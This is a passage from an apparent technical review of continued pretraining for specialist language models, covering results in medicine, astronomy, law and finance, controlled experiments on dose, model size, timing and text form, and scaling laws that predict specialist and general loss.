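|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 31.7 | 34.6 (+3.0) | 33.7 (+2.1) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 45.0 | 45.5 (+0.5) | 47.0 (+2.0) |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.5 | 58.1 (+0.6) | 59.9 (+2.4) |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.0 | 64.5 (−1.5) | 65.9 (−0.1) |

The largest model gained nothing, and the small gains in the other rows are probably slightly overstated, because Mannion and colleagues used test scores to choose which version to report. They tested the models at several points during training and reported the results from a third of the way through, because that version had improved on the most tasks.

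They made 56 comparisons on individual French medical tests, covering the four model sizes with and without merging, and report eight significant changes, seven of them gains. They call a change significant when the two scores, each with a margin of one standard error, do not overlap. If the errors were independent, two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in six, so this standard is much looser than the one Jeong and colleagues used. Applying the same rule to the published scores gives only five significant changes: four gains in the two smallest models and one loss in the largest.

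The training also caused forgetting, lowering most scores outside medicine. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on business questions in French, for example, fell from 35.6% to 26.2%. Merging reversed most of this damage. Mannion and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining may still be worthwhile for small models that have to run on a hospital's own computers, but they expect its benefits to shrink further as general models improve.

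The two French studies are similar enough to compare. Both teams trained on roughly a billion words, mostly from the same French archive of research papers, and used the same peak learning rate. Both tested their models on French translations of the same six medical subjects. On those subjects, the instruct version of Mistral 7B, released in 2023, rose from an average of 43.2% to 48.0%, while Qwen3 8B, released in 2025, went from 76.1% to 76.3%. Both studies used French, so training in a language other than English does not guarantee a gain. The results more likely differed because the newer model had already learned most of what the papers could teach it, although the teams' prompts and the length of training also differed.

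Jeong and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same trend. After fine-tuning, the two medical models built from Llama 3 won 25% and 50% of their comparisons on medical knowledge. Three of the four built from the older Llama 2 won 75%, while the fourth, Clinical-Camel, won neither of its two comparisons.

### Astronomy models on open-ended questions

The AstroSage models had gained 6 to 8 points on multiple-choice questions in their developers' own tests. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested them on problems from the American astronomy olympiad that required them to work out and explain their answers. This re-test is only partly independent, because several members of the team had helped build AstroSage.

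The researchers used 204 problems that needed no image. GPT-5 compared each answer with the official solution and scored it 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct or 0 if wrong. The average scores appear below as percentages.

| Astronomy model | Score | Nearest general model in the study | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B | 33.3 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 26.0 | +7.4 |
| AstroSage 8B | 10.0 | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 1.7 | +8.3 |
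| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | 8.3 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.0 | −3.7 |

The smaller AstroSage model's 8.3-point lead over the base version of Llama 3.1 8B is poor evidence that the astronomy text helped, for the same reason as the 35-point gain in French medicine. AstroSage 8B had also been through extensive fine-tuning and a merge with Meta's assistant, while the base version had no training in answering questions. The base version scored only half as much as a Llama assistant with an eighth of its parameters. Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant from the previous generation, scored 12.0%, 2 points above AstroSage 8B. The study did not include the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, which would have been the natural comparison.

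The comparison for the 70-billion-parameter model is fairer, since both models could follow instructions. The astronomy model's lead is close to the 6.5 points it gained on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the benefit extended beyond recalling facts. But the lead is 15 marks out of 204, each model answered each problem only once, and the astronomy model had also trained on worked reasoning. AstroLLaMA's deficit is about half as large. This fits the earlier finding that continued pretraining left Llama 3 8B's multiple-choice score almost unchanged, and the fine-tuning that followed may have done some harm.

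The choice of judge also affected the comparison. GPT-5 gave AstroSage 70B and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller general model from OpenAI, almost the same score, 33.3% and 32.8%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers, AstroSage rose to 36.3% and gpt-oss-20b to 48.8%, which put the general model 12.5 points ahead. GPT-5.5 scored about 70% with either judge.

Lama and colleagues say their study is not a definitive test of specialist training, because nobody had trained the strongest current general models on astronomy. The olympiad problems are also public, so any of the models' training data may include some of them.

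### Whether better data or different tests would show more

The negative results come mostly from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, trained on research papers. Training on papers had also done little for mathematics models and the early astronomy models, so re-tests of models trained mainly on papers are weak evidence of what better text would do. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) similarly argues that the effect on clinical models depends heavily on the quality of the text and how it fits what the model already knows.

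*Biomed-Enriched* (2025) provides some direct evidence that the selection of training text matters. It trained an unfinished Olmo 2 model on different selections of biomedical text while keeping the rest of the set-up the same. The selection designed for French did best on French medical exam questions. One selection can therefore beat another, but the gain over the starting model could still be small.

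Whether a gain appears can also depend on the kind of test. *MedMeta* (2026) compares Google's general model Gemma with its medical version, MedGemma, on writing the conclusions of medical reviews. AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher when the models worked from memory, but neither the AI judges nor human experts found a significant difference when both models received source material. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) asked models critical questions about a scientific article after giving them its full text, and found a significant difference between only one specialist model and its starting model. Medical training seems to help most when a model has to recall facts rather than look them up.

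### What a null result says about missing knowledge

Two models can tie in these studies even if one is better. One of the tests Jeong and colleagues used has 135 questions on anatomy. If two models get different results on 27 of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points, so a real gain of 5 points would usually count as a tie. On a test with 1,273 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the margin is about 2.5 points. The many ties are therefore consistent with small gains, such as the average of 1.6 points after fine-tuning, but not with the large, general improvements that some developers announced.

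The more serious limit is that most of the starting models had probably been trained on the specialist text already. Almost all the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested were trained mainly on papers from PubMed, and public collections used to train general models often include the same papers. The studies therefore mostly measure the effect of training a model again on familiar material. They provide little evidence about models that were never trained on the material because it is rare or new, or because the developer removed it.

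Llama 3 8B's large gains in chemical notation are the closest evidence on unfamiliar material, and they suggest the opposite, although most of them depended on an expanded vocabulary. Experiments that withhold knowledge and then restore it are a more direct test.

Null results from medicine therefore cannot support an inability argument that further training would add little to a model that lacks hazardous knowledge. They are more relevant to a model already trained on the public literature on a subject. Training it on the same text again will probably raise its scores by only a few points, so a careful test of the existing model should give a fair idea of what it could do afterwards. Better-written or unpublished material could still add more.

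The studies also show that an evaluator could easily mistake a formatting failure for missing knowledge. Someone who saw only the French medical score of Mistral's base version might have concluded that the model knew almost no medicine, and a developer might have used that score as evidence of safety. Tuning the prompt for the starting model, or fine-tuning that model on the test's format, guards against both this mistake and inflated gains.

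## Controlled experiments on what changes the size of the gain

Published specialist models differ in the amount and kind of specialist text, model size, field and later training all at once, so comparing two developers' gains cannot show which factor caused the difference. A few research groups have varied one factor while holding the others fixed, mostly in models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

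### Dose

The most detailed measurements of how the gain changes with the amount of training text come from German medicine. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, from the group behind the DeFineMed models, trained eight Qwen assistants, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on one pass through the group's collection of German medical web pages, about 9.5 billion tokens. The researchers saved each model at 18 points during training and merged every saved copy with its starting model. They tested each copy's knowledge with multiple-choice medical questions. To measure the quality of written answers, they had GPT-5-mini compare each copy's replies to 216 medical prompts with the starting model's replies and pick the better one.

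They then fitted a curve to each model's scores:

score(x) = start + (ceiling − start) · (1 − e^(−x/τ)),

where x is the dose in billions of tokens and τ sets how slowly the gain arrives. A model reaches 90% of its total gain when x is about 2.3 times τ.

| Measure | Median dose for 90% of the gain | Models with a clear curve |
|---|---|---|
| Judged quality of written answers | 1.7bn tokens | 8 of 8 |
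| Change in wording | 1.9bn tokens | 5 of 8 |
| Accuracy on medical questions | 3.5bn tokens | 6 of 8 |

Returns diminish quickly on such a curve. At the median rate for accuracy, half of the gain comes in about the first 1 billion tokens, and the last 6 billion tokens of the run add less than a tenth of it.

Judged quality levelled off first, mainly because the judge was rewarding style. Medical vocabulary and phrasing appear on almost every page of the training text, so nearly every training step reinforces them, while any one fact may appear on only a few pages. A model can therefore sound like an expert before it has learned many new facts. When GPT-5-mini scored each quality separately, helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped rising early, but factuality rose until the end of training, as did the multiple-choice scores. The researchers also compared how often each token appeared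 in a copy's replies and in the starting model's, without using a judge, and found that most of the change in wording came in the first 2 billion tokens of training.

A third test used 180 health conversations, with marking criteria written by doctors. Only two of the eight models ended training with higher scores than their starting models, the same two that had the clearest gains on the multiple-choice questions. If a hospital stopped training as soon as the answers read well, its model could sound more reliable than it is.

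The gap between 1.7 and 3.5 billion tokens is uncertain. Only six models had clear curves for both measures. Judged quality levelled off first in five of them, but the difference was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06). The estimates for individual models are also very imprecise. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the dose needed for 90% of the accuracy gain could be anywhere from 3.8 to 13.7 billion tokens, a range that extends past the end of the run. The saved copies also came from one long run in which the learning rate was still high at 3.5 billion tokens. A run planned to stop there, with the learning rate lowered gradually beforehand, might have produced a larger gain from the same text.

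These amounts of text do not apply to other fields. Code Llama still gained 4 to 7 points from 100 billion tokens of mostly Python after training on 500 billion tokens. A model may have more to learn from code than from German medical web pages, especially if it starts out weak at programming.

At the other extreme, a few million tokens can be enough to teach a model private facts. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 72B on 18.3 million tokens of manuals and other documents about JP1, a group of software products made by their employer, Hitachi. They mixed in about nine times as much general Japanese text, then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers that GPT-4 wrote from the manuals.

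The researchers tested the models on ten customer questions that had been too hard for the service desk. They asked each question alone, with the relevant passages from the manuals, and with the conclusions that a specialist would draw from those passages. After three passes through the documents, the trained model did as well with the question alone as the starting model did with the passages, so continued pretraining had solved the problem of recall. But the trained model still succeeded in only 39% of its attempts. It did much better, though not perfectly, when it received the conclusions, so its remaining weaknesses were in reasoning from the facts and writing a complete answer.

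Ten questions are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. In a separate check on 20 questions, specialists found 10 of the trained model's answers useful, compared with 7 from the starting model, 7 from the starting model with a document search, and 8 from GPT-4o. None of the answers could be sent to a customer unchanged. Tsunokake and colleagues also found that leaving out the general Japanese text helped the model memorise the manuals slightly better but made it worse at writing answers.

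### Model size

Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) found in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* that specialist text mattered more for larger models. They had expected the opposite, because larger models have room to learn specialist and general material together. They used classifiers to pick out Portuguese web pages on law, medicine and accounting, 8.4 billion tokens of each. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for 58.7 billion tokens, either seven times through one of these collections or once through the unfiltered pages.

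The tests were recent Brazilian professional exams. Instead of counting correct answers, the researchers computed

perplexity = 1 / p(correct letter),

averaged over the questions, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right option. A model that gives it 50% scores 2, and lower is better. This measure can detect small improvements, but some of them would not change the option that the model picks.

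Specialist text beat the unfiltered pages at every model size in all three fields. As the models grew, the advantage stayed roughly constant in law and widened in medicine and accounting. However, the medicine and accounting collections contain much text that is barely on topic, because the researchers had to loosen their filters to find enough.

In the best-known result, which concerns efficiency, the 14-billion-parameter model reached its best score in law after 12.6 billion specialist tokens, 4.3 times fewer than it needed with general text. For the smallest model the ratio was 1.6. Both ratios imply that the best score with general text came at about 54 billion tokens, near the end of the run. The ratio therefore grew because the larger model peaked sooner on the specialist text, after one and a half passes instead of four. The likely explanations are that it learned faster and that it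 began to overfit sooner, which means memorising the repeated pages instead of learning anything more general from them.

In the German study, the largest Qwen2.5 model gained more in total than the smallest, although larger models gained far less per unit of computing. For each 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, judged quality rose by 63 points in the smallest model and by 5 in the largest. But a larger model needs more operations for every token, and the largest run used about 20 times as many as the smallest. Multiplying gain per operation by operations used gives total gains of about 13 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. The same calculation for Qwen3 gives about 11 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 8 at 4 billion, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower after the training than before.

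Model size showed no consistent effect on accuracy on the medical questions either. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model had the largest relative gain, and the smallest model finished slightly below its starting accuracy. In the Qwen3 family, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had the largest relative gain, and the largest model's accuracy hardly changed.

Model size probably has two opposing effects on the gain. A larger model learns more from each page, but it usually knows more of the content already. In French medicine, Qwen3 8B gained nothing from papers that helped smaller models. The largest Minerva model, by contrast, gained the most on MATH, where it had started low. Parameter count is a poor guide to the gain unless one also knows what the model had already learned.

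### Distance from earlier training, and timing

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by Christina Baek, Pratyush Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI, examines what a developer loses by saving specialist text for the end of training. The team pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained only on general text. For others, up to 5% of the tokens came from a 300-million-token collection of chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs, which the team repeated up to 33 times to reach that share. The team then trained every model on the specialist collection alone until the model's loss on held-out specialist text stopped falling. The team calls this last stage fine-tuning, but it amounts to continued pretraining.

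| Collection | Reduction in final loss from early exposure | General-only model's pretraining tokens, relative to those needed with early exposure | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

Both groups of models went through the last stage, so these figures measure the difference that remained after late training, not the gain from late training itself. Small differences in loss can matter for test scores. Early exposure to proofs raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of MATH by up to 6 points, and early exposure to music notation raised accuracy on music theory by up to 4 points.

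DatologyAI says the effect in chemistry is small because ordinary web text is already closer to chemistry text than to music notation. Three fields are too few to establish this, and standard measures of text similarity disagreed about which field was closest to the general text. Only the loss after the last stage of training ranked the three correctly, so it can't be used to forecast the effect before training.

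A separate translation experiment gives better evidence for the effect of distance. The team pretrained small models on English with varying amounts of Japanese, then trained them to translate English into Japanese. When the share of Japanese in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of including translated sentences early rose from about 2% to about 5%. The task and the translated sentences stayed the same, so the difference must come from the amount of Japanese in pretraining.

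Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simple measure, based on token frequencies, of how much closer the added text is to the target than ordinary web text is. In their smallest models, with 70 million parameters, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement, and the relationship was weaker in larger models. In their billion-parameter model, mathematical text lowered the loss on school word problems by 0.091 and code lowered it by 0.015, while general instructions did not lower it.

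They also varied when the specialist text entered training and its share of the mixture. Models tolerated a high share of code if it came early but needed a lower share if it came late, and raising the share did not make up for a late start. DatologyAI likewise found that mixing 10% or 20% general text into the last stage slowed overfitting but did not close the gap with models that had trained on the specialist text early. This is probably because a model can train on a small collection many times without memorising it if the collection is mixed with varied text. When the model trains on the collection alone, it starts to overfit after about five passes.

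Very small collections are an exception. With 3 or 30 million tokens of music notation, early exposure stopped helping in pretraining runs of 120 billion tokens or more, and sometimes did harm, because the model had to reread the same text so often. For the 30-million-token collection, adding the text during the last 20 billion tokens worked better. With 300 million tokens, early exposure helped throughout, and its advantage grew with model size up to 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

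When a field is close to what a model was already trained on, the gain can disappear or turn into a loss. *ADEPT* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary continued pretraining on the base version of Qwen3 1.7B. After training on mathematical web pages and problems, the model's GSM8K score fell from 57.6% to 51.9%. After training on medical text, its score on one set of medical exam questions stayed at about 48.4%, while its scores on two others fell by 1 to 2 points. The researchers were promoting a rival method and had little reason to optimize the ordinary one, but the results fit the French experiments with Qwen3.

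### Form of the text

Training on scientific papers had done little to improve mathematics and astronomy models, and the MiST team found that rewritten security text worked better than a larger amount of raw text. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of scientific text, using the same dose and starting model for each.

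The researchers kept the papers' wording and had a Qwen model add a request to write each paper, a plan for the whole, and some thoughts before every section, which roughly doubled the length. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B on 50 billion tokens each. One copy read only general educational web pages. The others read 20 billion tokens of those pages and 30 billion tokens of papers, either raw or expanded by a Qwen model of one of three sizes. Every copy then went through the same fine-tuning for writing or, in a separate experiment, for reasoning.

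| Continued pretraining | Writing, judged by GPT-5.5 | Writing, average of three AI judges | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| General web pages | 51.1 | 52.7 | 44.3 |
| Raw papers | 52.1 | 54.4 | – |
| Papers expanded by a 4B model | 54.3 | 58.4 | 46.8 |
| Papers expanded by a 9B model | 53.5 | 56.3 | 46.7 |
| Papers expanded by a 27B model | 53.6 | 56.8 | 45.7 |

Training on raw papers raised GPT-5.5's writing scores for the model by only 0.2 points, while training on expanded papers raised them by 1.6 to 2.4, even though the expanded versions contained only about half as much original paper text. Training on general web pages lowered both averages, so extra training alone cannot explain the difference.

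But the gain in writing may have little to do with science. The fine-tuning examples for writing also put deliberation before an answer, so the expanded papers let the model practice a format it would use later. On the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, the model scored 39.6% without continued pretraining and between 37.6% and 40.4% with expanded papers, a difference of a few questions at most. The reasoning experiment did not include raw papers, so it cannot show whether the added plans helped with reasoning.

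On a test of questions about research papers, the model scored 39.8 without continued pretraining and 35.9 after training on raw papers, the clearest sign that raw papers can make a model worse. After training on expanded papers, it scored between 38.5 and 43.0. Xu and colleagues ran each version only once, on a single starting model, and relied on AI judges to score writing, so the ranking of the three expanded versions could easily change.

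The experiment also shows why a developer cannot choose text by training loss alone. Loss measures how predictable the text is to the model, and predictable text is not necessarily useful. The papers expanded by the smallest model had a higher loss than the raw papers (1.453 against 1.422), yet training on them produced the best writing. The general web pages had the highest loss (1.953), and training on them produced the worst.

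### Later training

Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, studied what happens to the gain after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained more than 100 models, most of them built by joining Qwen3 1.7B or 4B to specialised networks that read biological data such as DNA sequences. One task was to work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease, and another was to choose the most promising drug target for a disease. The researchers held back some molecular pathways and one disease, the liver cancer hepatoblastoma, from training so that they could test the models on unfamiliar cases.

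Models first trained on general web text about biology did better at almost every stage than models that skipped this step. The researchers report that the benefit on familiar cases was modest after fine-tuning and larger after reinforcement learning, and that unfamiliar cases benefited most. Their explanation is that without this step, later training has to teach biological language, the task format and the reasoning all at once.

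With fine-tuning alone, the smaller model's accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% to 90% as it trained for longer on the same DNA examples. On new pathways, its accuracy peaked at around 73% and then fell back to 68%. The model was learning patterns that held only for the training cases, which helps to explain why a broader background in biology would matter more on new ones.

The evidence about reinforcement learning is weaker than the headline finding suggests. The discussion of continued pretraining gives exact figures only for the smaller model on unfamiliar DNA cases. There, on a scale from 0 to 1, the benefit was 0.2 after fine-tuning and 0.08 after reinforcement learning, the opposite order from the headline finding. The comparison models also had no continued pretraining of any kind, so some of the benefit could have come from training on more text in general.

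Experiments outside biology suggest that the benefit of continued pretraining may sometimes be larger after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained very small models on artificial arithmetic and found that reinforcement learning helped most when a model could already solve some of the harder problems. It raised the share of the hardest problems solved within 128 attempts by more than 22 points when models had limited earlier practice on such problems, but added little when earlier training had covered the material thoroughly. Continued pretraining could therefore matter a great deal if it gives a model partial ability where it had none, even if the model's test score hardly changes at first. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews similar work, including a case in which a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning began to improve again after further training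 on text rich in useful reasoning habits.

A mid-trained model kept its lead on software tasks through a short run of reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gave a model 100 billion tokens of mid-training. After fine-tuning, it solved 63.2% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 61.2% for the same model without mid-training. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the scores were 63.0% and 60.4%. The researchers ran the test only once and say that 20 steps are too few to show whether mid-training increases what reinforcement learning can add.

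Later training can also shrink a gain when it teaches the same skill, as fine-tuning on worked solutions did in mathematics. But when later training builds on the specialist text, testing right after continued pretraining may understate the effect, as happened with OctoThinker and with MiST on vulnerable code.

| Factor | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
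| Dose | The gain rises quickly and then levels off, with style ahead of knowledge | Moderate for levelling off; weak for the lag in knowledge (six models, p = 0.06) | Code models still improved after hundreds of billions of tokens; millions can suffice for private facts |
| Model size | No consistent effect on the total gain; larger models learn from fewer tokens but often know more already | Moderate, but only up to 14 billion parameters and with different measures | The advantage of specialist over general text widened with size in Portuguese medicine and accounting |
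| Distance from earlier training | Less familiar fields bring larger gains | Strong in small controlled experiments; moderate across real fields | Measures of similarity disagree about which field is more distant |
| Timing | Early exposure beats late exposure alone | Moderate, with models of up to 3 billion parameters | Collections of about 30 million tokens or fewer |
| Form of the text | Explanations and added plans beat raw papers | Moderate; several fields agree, but the equal-dose test used one model and one run | Little change in reasoning or science scores |
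| Later training | The gain can grow, especially on unfamiliar tasks | Moderate for unfamiliar tasks; weak for reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning that teaches the same skill shrinks the gain |

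## How well scaling laws predict the gain

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to quantities its developer can choose, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the formula to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a larger or longer run before starting it. For continued pretraining, they can often predict the loss on specialist text to within 1%, but predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder.

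### The D-CPT law

Most laws for continued pretraining extend the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind published in 2022 for models trained from scratch:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The last two terms are power laws, so each doubling of N or D cuts the corresponding term by a fixed fraction. If β is 0.3, doubling D always cuts the last term by 19%, so the same number of extra tokens reduces it by less as D grows.

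Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, added the mixture ratio r:

L(N, D, r) = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ

The same formula is fitted separately to the losses on specialist and general text. In each case, L is the loss on that type of text and r is that type's share of the training data.

- E is the part of the loss that more parameters and more tokens cannot remove.
- A/N^α is the part due to the model's limited size.
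- B·r^η/D^β is the part that further training removes. It grows with r, so each extra token lowers the loss more when a larger share of the text is specialist.
- C/(r + ε)^γ is the cost of diluting the specialist text, which falls as r rises. The constant ε is usually about 0.1 and keeps the term finite when r is zero.

Que and colleagues fitted the law to Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on up to 26 billion tokens in each of six fields (code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine), with nine mixture ratios from 0 to 1. The main experiments took about 150,000 processor-hours. They then checked the law by predicting measurements they had left out of the fit.

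| Left out of the fit | Share of variation in specialist loss explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| Two of the nine mixture ratios | 97% |
| One of the three model sizes | 95% |
| A third of the range of doses | 91% |
| Two of the six fields (extended law) | 86% |

The law predicted results for a missing mixture ratio better than for a missing range of doses, where it explained only 84% of the variation in mathematics and 88% in code. Results in new fields were harder still to predict, so Que and colleagues added a term for how easily the model learns the field, which they estimated from the loss early in training and its fall over the first 5,000 steps. This method takes about 1% as much compute as the usual set of experiments, but it still requires a short training run on text from the new field.

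### Two mixtures for the same music collection

Suppose a developer has 5 billion tokens of music data and must decide how much general text to add. The total number of tokens is then 5 billion divided by r. Writing S for the fixed specialist dose and replacing D with S/r, the law becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B·r^(η+β)/S^β + C/(r + ε)^γ.

As r increases, the fourth term falls, but the third term now rises because a higher share of music means a shorter run. The loss can therefore be lowest at an intermediate share of music.

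Que and colleagues fitted the law for a 1.8-billion-parameter model using only measurements with less than 2 billion tokens of music. According to the fitted law, the best share for 5 billion tokens was 73.2%. They then trained models with that share and several others.

| | 20% music | 73.2% music |
|---|---|---|
| Music tokens | 5bn | 5bn |
| General tokens | 20bn | 1.8bn |
| Predicted music loss | – | 0.7328 |
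| Measured music loss | 0.7486 | 0.7309 |
| Typical probability given to the right token | 47.3% | 48.1% |

The prediction was off by 0.0019, or about 0.3%. The recommended mixture gave the lowest loss of the ten tested and needed about a quarter as many tokens as the 20% mixture. The exact optimum is less certain than this suggests. At 71% music the measured loss was 0.7391, and a smooth formula can't explain a change of 0.008 between two such similar mixtures, so some of the differences between neighbouring mixtures must be noise.

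The last row of the table also shows that a forecast of loss is little help in predicting skill. The better mixture raised the typical probability of the right token by less than one percentage point, and the scaling law does not predict whether the model writes better music.

### The critical mixture ratio

A developer usually also wants to limit forgetting. In *CMR Scaling Law*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) define the critical mixture ratio as the largest share of specialist text that keeps the loss on general data acceptable. They pretrained four models, with 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. They then trained each one on 20 billion more tokens with different shares of financial text.

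They fitted a separate curve for each model and share. For the smallest model with 25% financial text, the change in financial loss is

ΔL = 24.62425 · T^(−0.0019) − 24.77263,

where T is 100 at the end of the 20 billion tokens. At that point T^(−0.0019) is about 0.991, so the loss has fallen by 0.363. The same calculation with their other constants gives the following changes for the smallest model.

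| Share of financial text | Change in financial loss | Change in general loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | −0.322 | +0.004 |
| 25% | −0.363 | +0.008 |
| 50% | −0.41 | +0.017 |
| 100% | −0.458 | +0.149 |

Doubling the share from 12.5% to 25% lowers the financial loss by only another 0.041. Doubling it from 50% to 100% lowers the financial loss by about the same amount but raises the general loss almost ninefold.

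Gu and colleagues set two conditions for an acceptable share of specialist text. The general loss must end no more than 0.05 above its starting value, and it must have roughly stopped rising by the end of training. General loss typically rises at first and then falls, and it starts falling later when the share is higher. In practice, the second condition determines the highest acceptable share. With 50% financial text, the smallest model's general loss is well within the 0.05 limit but still rising after 20 billion tokens, so that share does not qualify.

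The estimated critical ratio for financial text is 29.8% for the smallest model, 34.9% at 940 million parameters, 41.4% at 1.6 billion and 47.8% at 3.1 billion. Larger models can apparently train on a larger share of specialist text without lasting damage. For academic papers, which made up about 10% of the original training data, the smallest model's ratio is higher, at 36.7%. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on a familiar field disrupts the model less, but a comparison of two fields is weak evidence.

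These ratios depend heavily on what change in general loss the researchers count as acceptable. Que and colleagues used their law to find the largest share of chemistry text that would raise a 1.8-billion-parameter model's general loss by no more than 3% over 10 billion tokens. That share was 92.4%, more than twice the critical ratio that Gu and colleagues found for a model of similar size. Both teams predicted losses accurately. Que and colleagues predicted a general loss of 2.9458 for the chemistry model and measured 2.9445, while Gu and colleagues predicted the financial loss at an untried share to within 0.05%. The teams studied different fields and starting models, but they also set different limits on general loss. Que and colleagues allowed a rise of about 0.086, well above Gu and colleagues' tolerance, and did not require the loss to start falling again.

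Both laws also make wrong predictions at the extremes. Que and colleagues found that when general text made up 5% or less of the data, general loss rose with further training, although their formula predicts that it should fall. Their law therefore can't forecast forgetting for developers who train on specialist text alone. The financial curve above eventually predicts a loss below zero, which is impossible, but only after far more text than exists. The formulas fit the measured range well but don't explain why the loss falls.

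### Accounting for earlier training

The D-CPT law has no term for how long the starting model was trained. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025) added one in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, using the number of pretraining tokens per parameter (P). They pretrained models with 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters on English and Arabic, then continued training them on French. They fitted their laws to models with P = 15 and P = 31 and used them to predict the losses of models with P = 279.

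The paper models the effect of earlier training in two ways. In one, earlier training lowers the whole loss curve through an added term, F/P^η. In the other, it makes each new token less effective through a smaller exponent β. The table shows the average error at 279 tokens per parameter.

| Law | French | English and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| D-CPT, ignoring earlier training | 3.43% | 3.91% |
| Lower curve | 2.08% | 1.18% |
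| Less effective tokens | 1.83% | 2.27% |
| Both effects | 0.67% | 4.65% |

The combined law cut the error on French by four fifths but did worse than D-CPT on the original languages, so a developer choosing one formula in advance might have chosen badly. When the researchers added 20 measurements from the smallest model at 279 tokens per parameter, all three new laws had errors between 0.7% and 1.2% on both French and the original languages, though the combined law's error on French rose slightly, to 0.74%. Taking a few low-compute measurements at the right stage mattered more than the choice of formula.

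A small percentage error can also be large compared with the difference between two mixtures. On a loss of 1.8, an error of 3.43% is about 0.06, more than three times the difference between the two music mixtures. Even an error of 0.67% is 0.012, so a forecast that accurate might not be enough to identify the better of two similar mixtures.

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, describe earlier training in another way. They measure the starting model's loss on the new text, then ask how much computing a model trained from scratch on that text would need to reach the same loss. They call the answer the equivalent pretraining compute. If loss follows L(C) = L₀ + α·C^(−γ), where C is the number of arithmetic operations, then

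C_equivalent = (α / (L_start − L₀))^(1/γ).

The team adds in the computing planned for continued pretraining and uses the total to choose the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text used for each update).

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a starting loss of 2.08, the equivalent compute was 7.0 × 10²⁰ operations. The original training took about 2.9 × 10²³, roughly 400 times as much, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The planned run added 2.1 × 10²¹ operations, which implausibly implies that 55 billion new tokens, 82% of them from general web text, would count for three times as much as the first 6 trillion. Zhou and colleagues' curve may not describe a model this large, because they derived it from models with 100 and 500 million parameters.

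The method still chose good training settings. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3 on a set of tests, compared with 51.0 at a slightly lower learning rate and 47.6 at one ten times as high. But the team did not use equivalent compute to forecast skill, so these scores are evidence only about the choice of settings.

### Small, repeated and uneven collections

Some specialist collections are much smaller than those used to fit the D-CPT law. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of American company filings. The loss on filings fell most in the first 200 million tokens and followed a power law with a small exponent, while the loss on Wikipedia text hardly changed.

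Ponnock attributes the small exponent to the repetitive language of filings, which a model can learn quickly. The low, constant learning rate could also have kept the curve shallow, but the experiment did not test this. Ponnock extrapolates that models with 32 or 70 billion parameters might need several billion tokens for a similar relative improvement, but this is a rough guess because it is based on only two model sizes.

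Developers with little text often repeat it, and the standard scaling laws do not account for the resulting overfitting. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* handles this by fitting two power laws, one for the falling loss on the training text and one for the growing gap between that loss and the loss on unseen text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a formula that treats all tokens as interchangeable fails completely when specialist text is scarce.

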